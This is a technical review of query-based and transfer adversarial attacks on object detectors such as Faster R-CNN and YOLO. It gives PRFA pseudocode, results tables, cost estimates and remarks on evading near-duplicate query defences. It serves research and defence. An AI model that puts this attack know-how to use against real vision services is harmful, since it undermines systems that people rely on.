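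The detector's score cutoff determines how much of its output an attacker can see. Researchers normally keep boxes with very low scores when they compute mAP, because a correct box can still add to recall even if its score is low. A product might show only boxes that score above 0.5. Published score-based attacks therefore probably use more information than an attacker would get from a real service.

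NES estimates a gradient from the effect of random noise. In the PRFA tests, it lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP only from 0.51 to 0.49 with 4,000 queries, while PRFA lowered it to 0.21. The detector's output evidently contains enough information for an attack if the attacker uses a suitable search method.

### Image size

Detectors usually work on larger images than classifiers. A 640 by 640 pixel colour image has 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 values, compared with 150,528 for a 224 by 224 image, a standard size for classifiers. In the GARSDC paper, Liang and colleagues say their attack had to choose more than two million values.

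The simplest way to estimate a gradient through queries is to change one value by a small amount $h$ and see how the attacker's loss $L$ responds:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ stands for a change to value $i$ alone. This takes one query for each value and one for the unchanged image. At 20 queries per second, a single gradient takes about 17 hours for the larger image and two hours for the smaller one. Ten updates, the number TOG uses, would take a week for the detector and most of a day for the classifier. The 4,000 queries allowed in the PRFA and GARSDC experiments would cover 0.3% of the larger image's values and 2.7% of the smaller one's.

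Neither is practical, so attackers who estimate gradients change many values at once in random directions. If an attacker tries $n$ directions at right angles to one another, the best available estimate is the part of the gradient that lies in those directions. The cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is typically about

$$\sqrt{n/d},$$

where $d$ is now the number of colour values. A cosine of 1 means a perfect estimate. With 4,000 queries it is about 0.06 for the larger image and 0.16 for the smaller one. The larger image has 8.2 times as many values, but the estimate is only 2.9 times worse by this measure.

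Large images make an attack harder, but a classifier that took 640 by 640 images would pose the same problem. The attacker can also make the search smaller by using a coarser perturbation. If every block of 20 by 20 pixels shares one value per colour, the attacker has only 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values to choose, fewer than the 4,000 queries available. Liang and colleagues found that reducing the search helped. Their genetic algorithm left YOLOX, a newer YOLO detector, with an mAP of 0.42 when it searched the whole image at once and 0.29 when it searched randomly chosen regions.

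Extra pixels can also help the attacker. Under an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, the largest change in the loss is, to a first approximation, $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to input value $i$. A larger image adds terms to this sum, though each one may be smaller. White-box attackers get this benefit without having to search for the perturbation through queries.

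### Different designs and the rest of the scene

An attacker with a surrogate detector avoids most of these queries, but the perturbation then has to transfer to the target. Classifiers differ mainly in their backbones, while detectors also differ in their templates, their number of stages and how they remove duplicates.

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) tested faint background patches on four one-stage and four two-stage detectors, and found that the attacks barely transferred between the two groups. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), however, images made to fool the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN also fooled the one-stage detector YOLO 9000, though making them required large changes to the pattern on the object.

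Some of this difficulty comes from the backbone, so it also applies to attacks on classifiers. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, a shared backbone mattered more for transfer than a shared task. A perturbation made on a segmentation network with a VGG backbone lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with the same backbone from 68.88 to 56.33. A perturbation made on another Faster R-CNN, with a different backbone, lowered it only to 66.63.

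Even when two detectors share a backbone, their other parts affect how well an attack transfers between them. Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD with a Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and attacked detectors with the same ResNet-50 backbone. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, lost 19.05% of its mAP, while FCOS lost 6.57% and DETR lost 7.37%.

Resizing is another obstacle. Chow and colleagues point out that some detectors, including YOLO and Faster R-CNN, accept images at different resolutions, so a perturbation may have to survive resizing and interpolation. Winter and colleagues show that resizing can weaken an attack even when the victim model stays the same. Their AFOG images reduced DETR's mAP from 80.3 to 13.23 at the size the attack produced, but only to 66.56 after being resized to the original dimensions. Interpolation blends neighbouring pixels, which probably destroys much of the finely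 tuned perturbation. Classifiers often resize their inputs too, but many use a single fixed size, so attackers can plan for the effect more easily.

The remaining explanation is context. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, argue that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because they take in the whole scene and often use other objects to detect each one. If an attacker tries to get a dog on a sofa labelled as an aeroplane, the sofa and the lamp beside it may still make "dog" the more likely label. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* likewise notes that in detectors such as YOLO 9000, pixels outside a box may influence its label.

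If pixels outside an object help decide its label, an attacker can use them. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) mentions several attacks that fool detectors with patches that don't touch the objects at all. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* uses background patches in this way, and one patch can disrupt more than one object when objects are close together. Nguyen and colleagues report that two-stage detectors tend to be harder to attack and attribute this partly to a smaller receptive field, the area of the image that influences a given feature. If that is right, relying on more context makes a detector easier to disrupt with a local change. Context plausibly makes a particular false label hard to produce, but it is a weak reason to think detectors are harder to attack in general, especially since classifiers use the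 background too.

### Why a detector can be the easier target

*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* gives the common argument that detectors are harder to attack because the attack has to hide both what an object is and where it is. Winter and colleagues note that an attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails, while an attack on a detector can succeed in several ways. The two views assume different goals. An attacker who wants nobody to notice the object has to remove every sign of it, but an untargeted attack only has to make the detector wrong. It can use whichever error is easiest, since a missed object, a wrong class and a badly placed box can all lower mAP.

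Small objects are another weak point. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* found them easier to disturb than large ones, and Nguyen and colleagues found the same for transferred attacks. This is probably partly because detectors are less sure of small objects to begin with. In the PRFA experiments, Faster R-CNN's mAP before the attack was 0.28 on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 0.74 on those larger than 96 by 96. A small object also has fewer good candidate boxes, so there may be fewer to replace one that the attack suppresses. Most classification benchmarks have one main object per image, often a large one, so they offer fewer small targets.

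Part of the apparent difficulty comes from how researchers define success. Suppose an attack makes each object vanish with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In images with seven objects, about the COCO average, it removes 90% of the objects on average, but it removes all seven in only $0.9^7$, or 48%, of images. If one surviving box counts as failure, the attack scores 48%, while an attack that fools a classifier on 90% of images scores 90%. The detector therefore looks almost twice as hard to fool, even though the attack is equally reliable on each object.

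Some attacks on detectors are judged by strict criteria and others by looser ones. According to Nguyen and colleagues, DPAttack, which changes a small number of pixels, counts as successful only if it suppresses every box in an image. EBAD succeeds if the detector gives one chosen object the intended label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. U-DOS, which applies the same perturbation to any image, has a strict measure, the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object, and a looser one, the average number of objects it still finds per image. PRFA's formal goal is strict, requiring every returned box to either fit badly or carry the wrong label, but its paper reports mAP, which also reflects partial success.

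### The missing comparison

None of these papers reports a fair test of whether detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, although one may exist elsewhere. The claim therefore rests on argument and indirect evidence. A fair test would use a classifier and a detector with the same backbone and image size, and give the attacker the same perturbation budget and number of queries against each. It would also need a shared definition of success, such as whether the model still names one chosen object correctly.

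Some of that evidence conflicts. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* reports that fooling a detector takes quite large changes to the object's pattern. DAG, published in the same year, fooled Faster R-CNN with changes that averaged less than one of the 255 colour steps. DAG could alter the whole image and never had to work on a physical object, so the difference may be due more to the attacks than to the detector. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* found that its attacks transferred between detectors, but less reliably than attacks on simple classifiers. That fits the common view that detectors are harder to attack, although the paper compares its attacks with classification attacks in general, without matching backbone or budget.

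The PRFA experiments come closer to a direct comparison because they test several attacks designed for classifiers on detectors. But they don't test a classifier under the same conditions, so NES's poor result could be due to the detector's output, the size of the images or the limit of 4,000 queries.

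## Query attacks by random search

Once a query attacker has turned the returned boxes and scores into one number, they can change the image, submit it again and check whether the number has fallen. Some attacks combine many such checks to estimate the gradient. Others try random changes and keep those that lower the number. Random search has worked much better than gradient estimation on detectors.

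### Four attacks borrowed from classification

Researchers designed NES, ZO-SignSGD, SignHunter and Square Attack for classifiers that return scores. Below, $H$ is the number the attacker wants to lower.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, built their attack on NES, short for natural evolution strategies. The attacker draws a pattern of random noise $u$, adds a little of it to the image, subtracts the same amount from a second copy, and submits both. With $n$ patterns, the estimated gradient is

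$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ H(x + \sigma u_i) - H(x - \sigma u_i) \right] u_i,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. This takes $2n$ queries. The attacker then moves every colour value one fixed step against the sign of $\hat g$ and clips the result to the budget, as TOG does with the true gradient. On a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the attack forced 99.2% of images into a randomly chosen wrong class. The median number of queries was 11,550.

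In *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle*, Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced ZO-SignSGD, which also steps by the sign of an estimated gradient. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) describes the NES attack as ZO-SignSGD with projection, so the two should perform about equally well. Liu and colleagues show that ZO-SignSGD needs $\sqrt{d}$ times as many steps as the same method with true gradients, where $d$ is the number of values to choose. For a 640 by 640 colour image, that factor is about 1,100, but it comes from a convergence bound and a real attack may do better.

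*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) describes SignHunter, which searches only for the sign of each derivative, not its size. The attacker starts with a guess that changes every colour value by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The attacker then reverses all the signs, then those in the first half of the list of values, then the second half, then each quarter, and so on, undoing any reversal that makes the result worse. After a full search, which takes about a million queries for a 416 by 416 image, the attack is at least as good as a single white-box step if the queries approximate the derivatives well. With 4,000 queries, the attacker gets down to blocks of about 250 values.

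Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, doesn't estimate anything:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and shift each colour in each stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ and apply it to every pixel in the square.
3. Submit the image. Keep the square if $H$ has fallen, otherwise discard it.
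4. Repeat with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule.

The squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters process small square windows of the image. For a given area, a square contains more complete windows than any other shape. On a ResNet-50 classifier, the attack needed an average of 73 queries using squares with one sign per colour, 93 using rectangles, and 401 using the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs. The stripes alone were usually enough on one of the three ImageNet classifiers in the paper, where the median number of queries was 1.

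Random search doesn't use gradients, so it also works on models whose gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues used it to cut the accuracy of one hardened classifier of handwritten digits to 2.4%, while a white-box attack with the same budget and 100 restarts left accuracy at 36.0%.

To attack detectors, Liang and colleagues kept all four search methods but used the objective from their own attack, PRFA. Differences between the results should therefore come mainly from how each method searches.

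### PRFA's objective

PRFA compares each box the detector returns with the real objects of the same class. If $s_n$ is the score of box $b_n$ and $g_m$ is the true box of object $m$, each pair contributes

$$h_{nm} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{IoU}(b_n, g_m) & \text{if } s_n \ge 0.90, \\ \lambda\,(s_n - r_n) & \text{if } s_n < 0.90, \end{cases}$$

where $r_n$ is the highest score of any other class for that box and $\lambda$ is a weight. $H$ is the sum over all pairs within each class. For a confident box, the attacker tries to move it off the object. For a less confident one, the attacker tries to lower its score.

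Suppose the detector finds the only dog in an image with a score of 0.97 and an IoU of 0.88, so the pair contributes 0.88 to $H$. A change that shifts the box until its IoU is 0.80 lowers $H$, so PRFA keeps it. A change that only lowers the score to 0.92 leaves $H$ unchanged. If the label switches to "cat" and there is no real cat in the image, the pair drops out of the sum and $H$ falls to zero. This effect of label changes is probably the main benefit of comparing boxes only within classes. Liang and colleagues justify the restriction as a way to save computation, but the detector returns few boxes after NMS, so there are few pairs to compare anyway.

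Summing over all pairs also avoids the jump when a program assigns each box to one object and a small shift changes the assignment. But the threshold at 0.90 creates another jump. If a box with an IoU of 0.85 drops from a score of 0.91 to 0.89, its contribution switches from 0.85 to $\lambda(0.89 - r_n)$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $r_n$ close to zero, $H$ rises to about 0.89, and the attack rejects a change that helped. A smaller $\lambda$ would prevent this, but the paper's list of settings omits its value.

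The term $r_n$ is also odd because the paper assumes that the detector returns only the score of the winning class. The paper's explanation of the formula mentions only that score, so the attack may leave $r_n$ out. Anyone who reimplements PRFA for an ordinary detector would have to omit it.

### How PRFA changes the image

PRFA starts from Square Attack and makes three changes to the search.

PRFA searches only where objects are likely to be. Liang and colleagues found that the strongest changes made by two gradient attacks, DAG and UEA, lay mostly on the outlines and key points of objects. PRFA can take its search area from a second detector, which supplies object masks or key points, or from the boxes the victim detector returns. All the reported experiments used only the victim's outputs, so the results don't depend on a second detector.

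PRFA also reverses the signs in one half of each square, split vertically or horizontally. A uniform square often covers one part of an object. Liang and colleagues expected two opposite halves to make the detector split the region into different boxes, which would disturb the original box. Their derivation relies on several approximations, so it works better as motivation than as proof. Results on classifiers weakly suggest the opposite, since uniform squares needed fewer queries than uniform rectangles and far fewer than squares with mixed signs.

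Finally, PRFA places several squares in one query, which helps it cover the objects early on. Both the number of squares and their size shrink on a schedule. For a 640 by 640 image the published settings give:

| Queries | Share of the image per square | Side in pixels | Squares per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 5% | 143 | 4 |
| 21–100 | 2.5% | 101 | 2 |
| 101–400 | 1.25% | 72 | 1 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.63% | 51 | 1 |
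| 1,001–2,000 | 0.31% | 36 | 1 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.16% | 25 | 1 |

The paper lists further halvings of the number of squares at queries 1,000 and 2,000, but the number is already 1 by then. PRFA therefore tries squares in parallel only during the first 100 queries. Over 4,000 queries it tries 4,140 squares, just 140 more than it would with one square at a time.

The whole search looks like this:

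```
input: image x, true boxes and labels, budget ε, query limit Q

area   ← regions inside the boxes the detector returns for x
best   ← x plus a starting pattern within the budget
H_best ← H(detector(best))

for q = 1 to Q:
    a, P  ← side length and number of squares for query q
    trial ← best
    repeat P times:
        pick a random a-by-a square in area
        for each colour, choose +ε or −ε for the square
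        reverse the sign in one half (vertical or horizontal split)
        write the square into trial, clipped to x ± ε
    H_trial ← H(detector(trial))
    if H_trial < H_best:
        best ← trial;  H_best ← H_trial
    if every returned box is misplaced or mislabelled:
        stop

return best
```

The signs for each colour follow Square Attack. The rule for keeping a change differs from the paper's wording, which says to update when the current score is "greater than the optimal score". Taken literally, that would keep perturbations that help the detector, because the attack is supposed to minimise $H$. The wording is probably a mistake, or refers to a score with the opposite sign.

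### The convergence argument

Liang and colleagues argue that Square Attack converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{Q}$ after $Q$ queries, and that trying $P$ squares at once improves this to $1/\sqrt{QP}$. They assume that the objective is smooth and that each query gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient with limited variance. Averaging $P$ estimates then reduces the variance by roughly a factor of $P$.

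Neither assumption holds for this attack. $H$ jumps when a box drops below the detector's cutoff, when NMS keeps a different box, and when a score crosses 0.90. Between jumps, $H$ can be flat, for example when the detector finds nothing, and its gradient is zero throughout those regions.

A more basic problem with the averaging step is that averaging four estimates requires measuring each square's effect separately, which takes four queries. PRFA submits all four squares together and gets one value of $H$. If one square lowers $H$ by 0.05 and the others raise it by a total of 0.03, the attack keeps all four, including those that raise $H$. If the others raise it by 0.06, the attack discards all four, including the one that lowers $H$.

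Square Attack's convergence guarantee is limited. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove convergence for a smooth objective without projection, and one of their assumptions fails for the squares they use in the attack. The assumption holds for a variant in which every pixel in the square gets its own random sign, but that variant needs about twice as many queries. The proof also shows only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen far from a successful attack.

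A simpler, practical reason to use several squares is that, at the start of the search, a query that disturbs four places is more likely to hit something important than a query that disturbs one. This heuristic is reasonable, but it has to be tested by experiment.

### Results on four detectors

Liang and colleagues attacked the first 100 images of the COCO validation set with a perturbation budget of 0.05, or 12.75 of the 255 colour steps. Each attack had about 4,000 queries per image. They tested the attacks on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCOS and ATSS, which selects its positive and negative training examples adaptively. The table gives mAP on the COCO average.

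| Victim | Clean | NES | ZO-SignSGD | SignHunter | Square Attack | PRFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

PRFA removed 59% of Faster R-CNN's clean mAP, while Square Attack removed 45%. The two attacks were almost equally effective on YOLOv3, and Square Attack was more effective on FCOS. PRFA used fewer queries on all four detectors. On Faster R-CNN it averaged 3,331 queries, compared with 3,786 for Square Attack, but on ATSS the difference was only 5 queries.

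A hundred images are too few to measure differences of 0.01 or 0.02 reliably. At about seven objects per image, they contain roughly nine objects for each of COCO's 80 classes. Some of the detailed scores rose under attack, such as FCOS's mAP on large objects, which went from 0.74 to 0.77 under NES. The gap of 0.07 between PRFA and Square Attack on Faster R-CNN looks more reliable, though the paper gives no error bars. Both random-search attacks did much better than NES and ZO-SignSGD on every detector.

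The average query counts also depend heavily on the limit the researchers set, and don't show how many queries a successful attack takes. NES averaged exactly 4,000 on three of the detectors, which suggests that each failed attack was counted as 4,000 queries. PRFA's average of 3,331 on Faster R-CNN could then come from as few as 17 images on which it succeeded almost at once and 83 on which it ran to the limit, or from more images on which it succeeded late.

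Results for Square Attack allow a rough comparison between classifiers and detectors, which the literature otherwise lacks. With the same perturbation budget of 0.05 for both, it fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on every correctly classified test image, using 73 queries on average. Against a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, it used 3,786 queries, and the detector kept more than half of its mAP. The detector looks much harder to attack, though the attack on it had to spoil every box, while the attack on the classifier could stop as soon as one label changed. The images probably also differed in size.

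NES may have done badly partly because 4,000 queries are too few. It needed a median of 11,550 on a classifier, though for the harder task of producing one particular wrong label. It can also do better on detectors when the search space is smaller. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) use NES-style updates to colour a compact patch and a separate method to place it. The patch grows only when progress stalls. They report strong suppression of objects in YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantial suppression in YOLOS, a transformer detector. Patches usually change their pixels far more than PRFA's budget allows, so these results aren't comparable with those in the table.

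### What each part of PRFA adds

The ablation, in which Liang and colleagues added the parts step by step, covers only Faster R-CNN.

| Version | mAP | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Squares anywhere in the image | 0.28 | 3,787 |
| Squares in the object area | 0.26 | 3,667 |
| Object area and sign flip | 0.24 | 3,342 |
| Object area and several squares | 0.22 | 3,513 |
| All three (PRFA) | 0.21 | 3,331 |

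Trying several squares at once lowered mAP more than the flip did, but the flip saved more queries. The larger drop in mAP is surprising because the attack tries several squares at once only during the first 100 queries. Large squares placed early may give the rest of the search a good starting point, or part of the difference may be chance.

The paper attributes 29% of the reduction in mAP and 97% of the reduction in queries to the flip, but it measures the first from the plain squares and the second from the squares in the object area. The flip accounts for 71% of the reduction in queries if both are measured from the plain squares, and 40% of the reduction in mAP if both are measured from the squares in the object area. Its contribution also depends on the order in which the changes are added. Once the attack already uses several squares, adding the flip lowers mAP by just 0.01, and at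 an IoU threshold of 0.5 it makes the attack slightly weaker, raising mAP from 0.40 to 0.41.

Restricting the area had little effect on mAP, but it may help to hide the attack. Navaratnarajah and colleagues extend this idea with BlackCAtt, which finds a minimal set of pixels sufficient to cause a detection and attacks only those. Combined with Square Attack, it cut the altered share of the image from 98.7% to 7.2%, with a similar success rate.

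### Showing the images to other detectors

PRFA creates a perturbation using one detector's outputs, but it often works on other detectors. Each row below shows the detector PRFA queried, and each column shows the mAP of the detector tested on the perturbed images.

| Images made on | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
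| ATSS | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| FCOS | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

YOLOv3 did worse on images made for FCOS than on images made for YOLOv3 itself, so PRFA's search on YOLOv3 had evidently missed stronger perturbations within the same budget. This is a known risk of accepting only improvements, since the search can get stuck where every small change weakens the attack. The 0.24 mAP in the main results is therefore not the lowest that an attacker could reach with this budget.

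Liang and colleagues also transferred images from three gradient attacks on Faster R-CNN to other detectors. The gradient attacks were far more effective than PRFA against Faster R-CNN itself, but the best of them left ATSS at 0.39, YOLOv3 at 0.40 and FCOS at 0.42. PRFA's images for Faster R-CNN transferred better to all three detectors.

One explanation is that PRFA finds weaknesses that the detectors share. Another is that coarse blocks of colour at the full budget lower any detector's accuracy, even without optimisation. The success of Square Attack's starting stripes against classifiers makes the second explanation quite plausible. Placing the same number of squares at random, without queries, and measuring mAP would separate the two, but the paper doesn't report this control. In a similar test, Xie and colleagues shuffled DAG's perturbations and found that they then had almost no effect,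 but those perturbations were much fainter.

### The cost of thousands of queries

Ilyas and colleagues report that a commercial image classifier cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, after the first 2,500. At that rate, PRFA's 3,331 queries would cost about $8 per image, or about $800 for the 100 test images. An attacker could afford this for a few chosen photographs, but attacking every image in a large collection would be expensive because PRFA starts from scratch on each one. Current prices for object detection may be quite different.

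Time can limit the attack more than money does. At 20 queries per second the attack takes just under three minutes, and at one query per second it takes 55 minutes. The attacker also has to submit the same picture repeatedly with small digital changes. This is possible with a file uploaded to a website, but hard with a live camera, because the scene will change long before the search ends. An attacker could buy a copy of the victim's camera system and run the queries at home.

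PRFA's queries also resemble one another, which could expose the attack. From the 101st query on, each image it submits differs from the best one so far in a single square that covers at most 1.25% of the picture. An operator who stores a short fingerprint of every image can look for thousands of near-duplicates from one account. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) cites two such defences. Stateful detection takes past queries into account, and PIHA compares perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that stay similar when images look alike. Attackers could spread their queries over many accounts, and fixed cameras produce thousands of near-duplicates in normal use, so an operator would have to choose carefully what triggers an alarm. Liang and colleagues didn't test PRFA against any such defence.

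Operators can also make the answers less useful. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes defences for classifiers that add random noise to each query or alter the returned scores to mislead the attacker. Noise should hinder PRFA because the attack compares every trial with the best value so far. One reading lowered by noise could set $H_{\text{best}}$ too low, and the attack would then reject real improvements that don't beat it. An attacker can submit promising images several times and average the results, but that uses more queries.

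Even harmless preprocessing, such as resizing or compression, can weaken query attacks. Djilani and colleagues cite work in which query attacks were about seven times less effective when the attacker didn't know about the preprocessing. Attacks that accounted for it easily overcame it.

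## Evolutionary attacks and attacks that see less

Square Attack and PRFA keep only the best image found so far, while evolutionary attacks keep several perturbations and combine them. The earliest of these attacks on detectors also worked without confidence scores.

### A population of perturbations

In a genetic algorithm, the attacker starts with a set of perturbations, called the population, and submits each one to the detector. The attacker uses the output to give each perturbation a fitness score, such as the number of objects it hides minus a penalty for visible change. Fitter perturbations are more likely to survive. Crossover builds a new perturbation by taking some values from one survivor and the rest from another, and mutation changes a few values at random. The attacker then repeats the cycle with the new perturbations.

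Crossover suits images with several objects. Suppose perturbation A hides a dog on the left and perturbation B hides a car on the right. A search that keeps only one image has to give up one of these successes and find it again later. A child with the left half of A and the right half of B may hide both, and testing it takes one query. But every member of each generation needs its own query, so a population of 20 uses 4,000 queries in 200 generations.

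Wang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *An adversarial attack on DNN-based black-box object detectors*, introduced Evaporate Attack, which tries to hide every object in an image. Nguyen and colleagues describe it in their survey as a genetic algorithm joined with particle swarm optimisation. In a particle swarm, each perturbation $\delta$ has a velocity $v$ and remembers the best position $p$ it has held. It moves towards a mix of $p$ and the best position $g$ that any member has found:

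$$v \leftarrow w v + c_1 r_1 (p - \delta) + c_2 r_2 (g - \delta), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta + v,$$

where $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed weights and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers.

Evaporate Attack uses only the positions and labels of the returned boxes. It hid all objects in 84% of cases on YOLOv3 and 48% on Faster R-CNN.

*A CMA-ES-Based Adversarial Attack Against Black-Box Object Detectors* (Lyu, Tan and Xue, 2021) uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). CMA-ES draws perturbations from a normal distribution and ranks them by fitness. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones and stretches it in the directions where they were found. Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking, jumps in the fitness score, which happen often with detectors, have little effect on it.

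The distribution's shape is stored in a matrix, which would have about 135 billion distinct entries for the 519,168 colour values of a 416 by 416 image. Lyu and colleagues therefore reduced the number of values to search and changed pixels only inside the object's box. The attack hid one chosen object in 86% of cases, with 5,124 queries on average, and all objects in an image in 74%, with 6,154 queries. If each object vanished independently with probability 0.86, two objects would both vanish 74% of the time, so either the test images held few objects or objects in the same image tended to vanish together.

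Differential evolution is a related method that creates new candidates by adding the scaled difference between two members of the population to a third. In *Adversarial attack algorithm for object detection based on improved differential evolution* (2022), Ye, Wang and colleagues applied it to YOLOv3 and Fast R-CNN and reported an improvement of up to 33% over other black-box attacks.

These dates contradict Liang and colleagues' claim that PRFA was, to the best of their knowledge, the first query-based black-box attack on object detection. PRFA appeared at a conference in 2021, but Wang and colleagues had published Evaporate Attack on 1 July 2020. Evaporate Attack is query-based because it improves an image using only the detector's predictions, which it must query the detector to get. The CMA-ES paper, published in May 2021, reports its query counts. PRFA may still be the first detection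 attack to use a random search over squares guided by scores.

Because of this oversight, the experiments compare PRFA only with attacks borrowed from classification and don't show whether it beats the earlier evolutionary attacks.

### GARSDC: false boxes as a second goal

Liang and colleagues presented GARSDC (genetic algorithm with random subset selection and divide-and-conquer) at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022. The attack is designed to reduce true positives, the boxes that match a real object, and increase false positives, the boxes that don't.

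Let $p_i(c)$ be the score that box $i$ gives to class $c$, and $c_i$ the label the detector assigns to the box. For each group of boxes, the attack computes

$$f = \sum_i \left[ \max_{l \neq c_i} p_i(l) - p_i(c_i) \right],$$

and it minimises $\tfrac12(-f_{tp}) + \tfrac12 f_{fp}$. Suppose the detector finds the only dog with a score of 0.90, and the next-best class for that box scores 0.05. The objective is then half of 0.85, or 0.425. If the perturbation also creates a false "chair" with a score of 0.70 and a runner-up of 0.10, the objective falls to 0.125, even though the dog's box hasn't changed. The attack therefore gets credit for inventing objects as well as for weakening real ones.

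Like PRFA's objective, the formula includes the runner-up's score, which an ordinary detector doesn't return.

When an attack suppresses an object's best box, other boxes take its place. Liang and colleagues expect the false boxes to block these replacements. A badly placed "dog" box can do this by making NMS delete well-placed "dog" boxes, as in ShiftAttack. A false "chair" box can't make NMS delete a "dog" box when NMS treats each class separately, but it can still lower mAP by ranking above correct "chair" detections elsewhere in the test set. The experiments don't separate these two effects, so the lower mAP doesn't prove that blocking occurs.

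The paper presents the two goals as a multi-objective problem, in which a solution is Pareto-optimal if no other solution does at least as well on both goals and better on one. In practice, it gives each goal a fixed weight of one half, which makes the problem an ordinary single-objective search.

### How GARSDC searches

The population has only two members, both perturbations computed with gradients on surrogate detectors. One surrogate is Faster R-CNN with a ResNet backbone, and the other is SSD with VGG16. Liang and colleagues chose different backbones to make the population more varied. ResNet has shortcuts that carry features past some layers, while VGG16 is a plain chain of layers. Of the more than 40 detectors they had examined, over 80% used ResNet or a close relative. Each perturbation takes 20 gradient steps, because with more steps it began to fit the surrogate too closely.

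The search then works on small parts of the image:

1. Pick a random patch covering 5% of the image. The patches shrink on the same schedule as PRFA's squares.
2. Score both perturbations on this patch, weighting each detected box by its IoU with the patch. If no box overlaps the patch, discard it.
3. Split the patch into four parts. In each part, let the weaker perturbation copy values from the stronger one and mutate. The crossover rate is 0.8 and the mutation rate 0.3.
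4. Merge the results, keep the best version and pick a new patch.

With a population of two, this is closer to a random search from a good starting point than to a typical genetic algorithm, which uses a large population. Liang and colleagues also give a guarantee for the divide-and-conquer step, but it has little bearing on the attack. It assumes that adding more changes never makes the result worse, and the expected number of evaluations grows with $z^2|s|$, where $|s|$ is the number of values in the patch and $z$ is the number the search may select. A patch covering 5% of two million values contains 100,000 values, so even with $z = 100$ the product is a billion, while the attack is limited to 4,000 queries.

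### What GARSDC gains over PRFA

The tests used part of the COCO validation set, with the same perturbation budget of 0.05 and limit of 4,000 queries as the PRFA experiments.

| Victim | Clean mAP | Square Attack | PRFA | GARSDC | PRFA queries | GARSDC queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 3,500 | 1,837 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3,395 | 3,106 |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 3,570 | 1,838 |
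| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 3,697 | 2,817 |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 3,220 | 2,691 |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 3,925 | 2,938 |

GARSDC beat PRFA on all six detectors and removed 93% of ATSS's clean mAP. DetectoRS kept the most mAP. Liang and colleagues think this may be due to its switchable atrous convolution, a layer that can vary how widely its filters spread over the image.

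PRFA averages 3,551 queries per image over the six detectors and GARSDC averages 2,538, a saving of 1,013 queries, or 29% (the paper's text gives the saving as 980). The abstract describes this as a reduction "by about 1000 times", but 1,000 is roughly the number of queries saved, not the factor by which they fell.

The ablation shows where the improvement comes from. "ResNet start" means that the search begins with the perturbation from the ResNet surrogate.

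| Version | GFL mAP | GFL queries | YOLOX mAP | YOLOX queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRFA | 0.31 | 3,571 | 0.31 | 3,220 |
| PRFA with the two-part objective | 0.27 | 3,604 | 0.28 | 3,109 |
| PRFA with ResNet start | 0.21 | 3,359 | 0.31 | 3,175 |
| Genetic algorithm on the whole image, ResNet start | 0.25 | 3,401 | 0.42 | 3,600 |
| The same on random patches | 0.20 | 3,133 | 0.29 | 3,201 |
| The same with divide and conquer | 0.18 | 3,037 | 0.31 | 3,170 |
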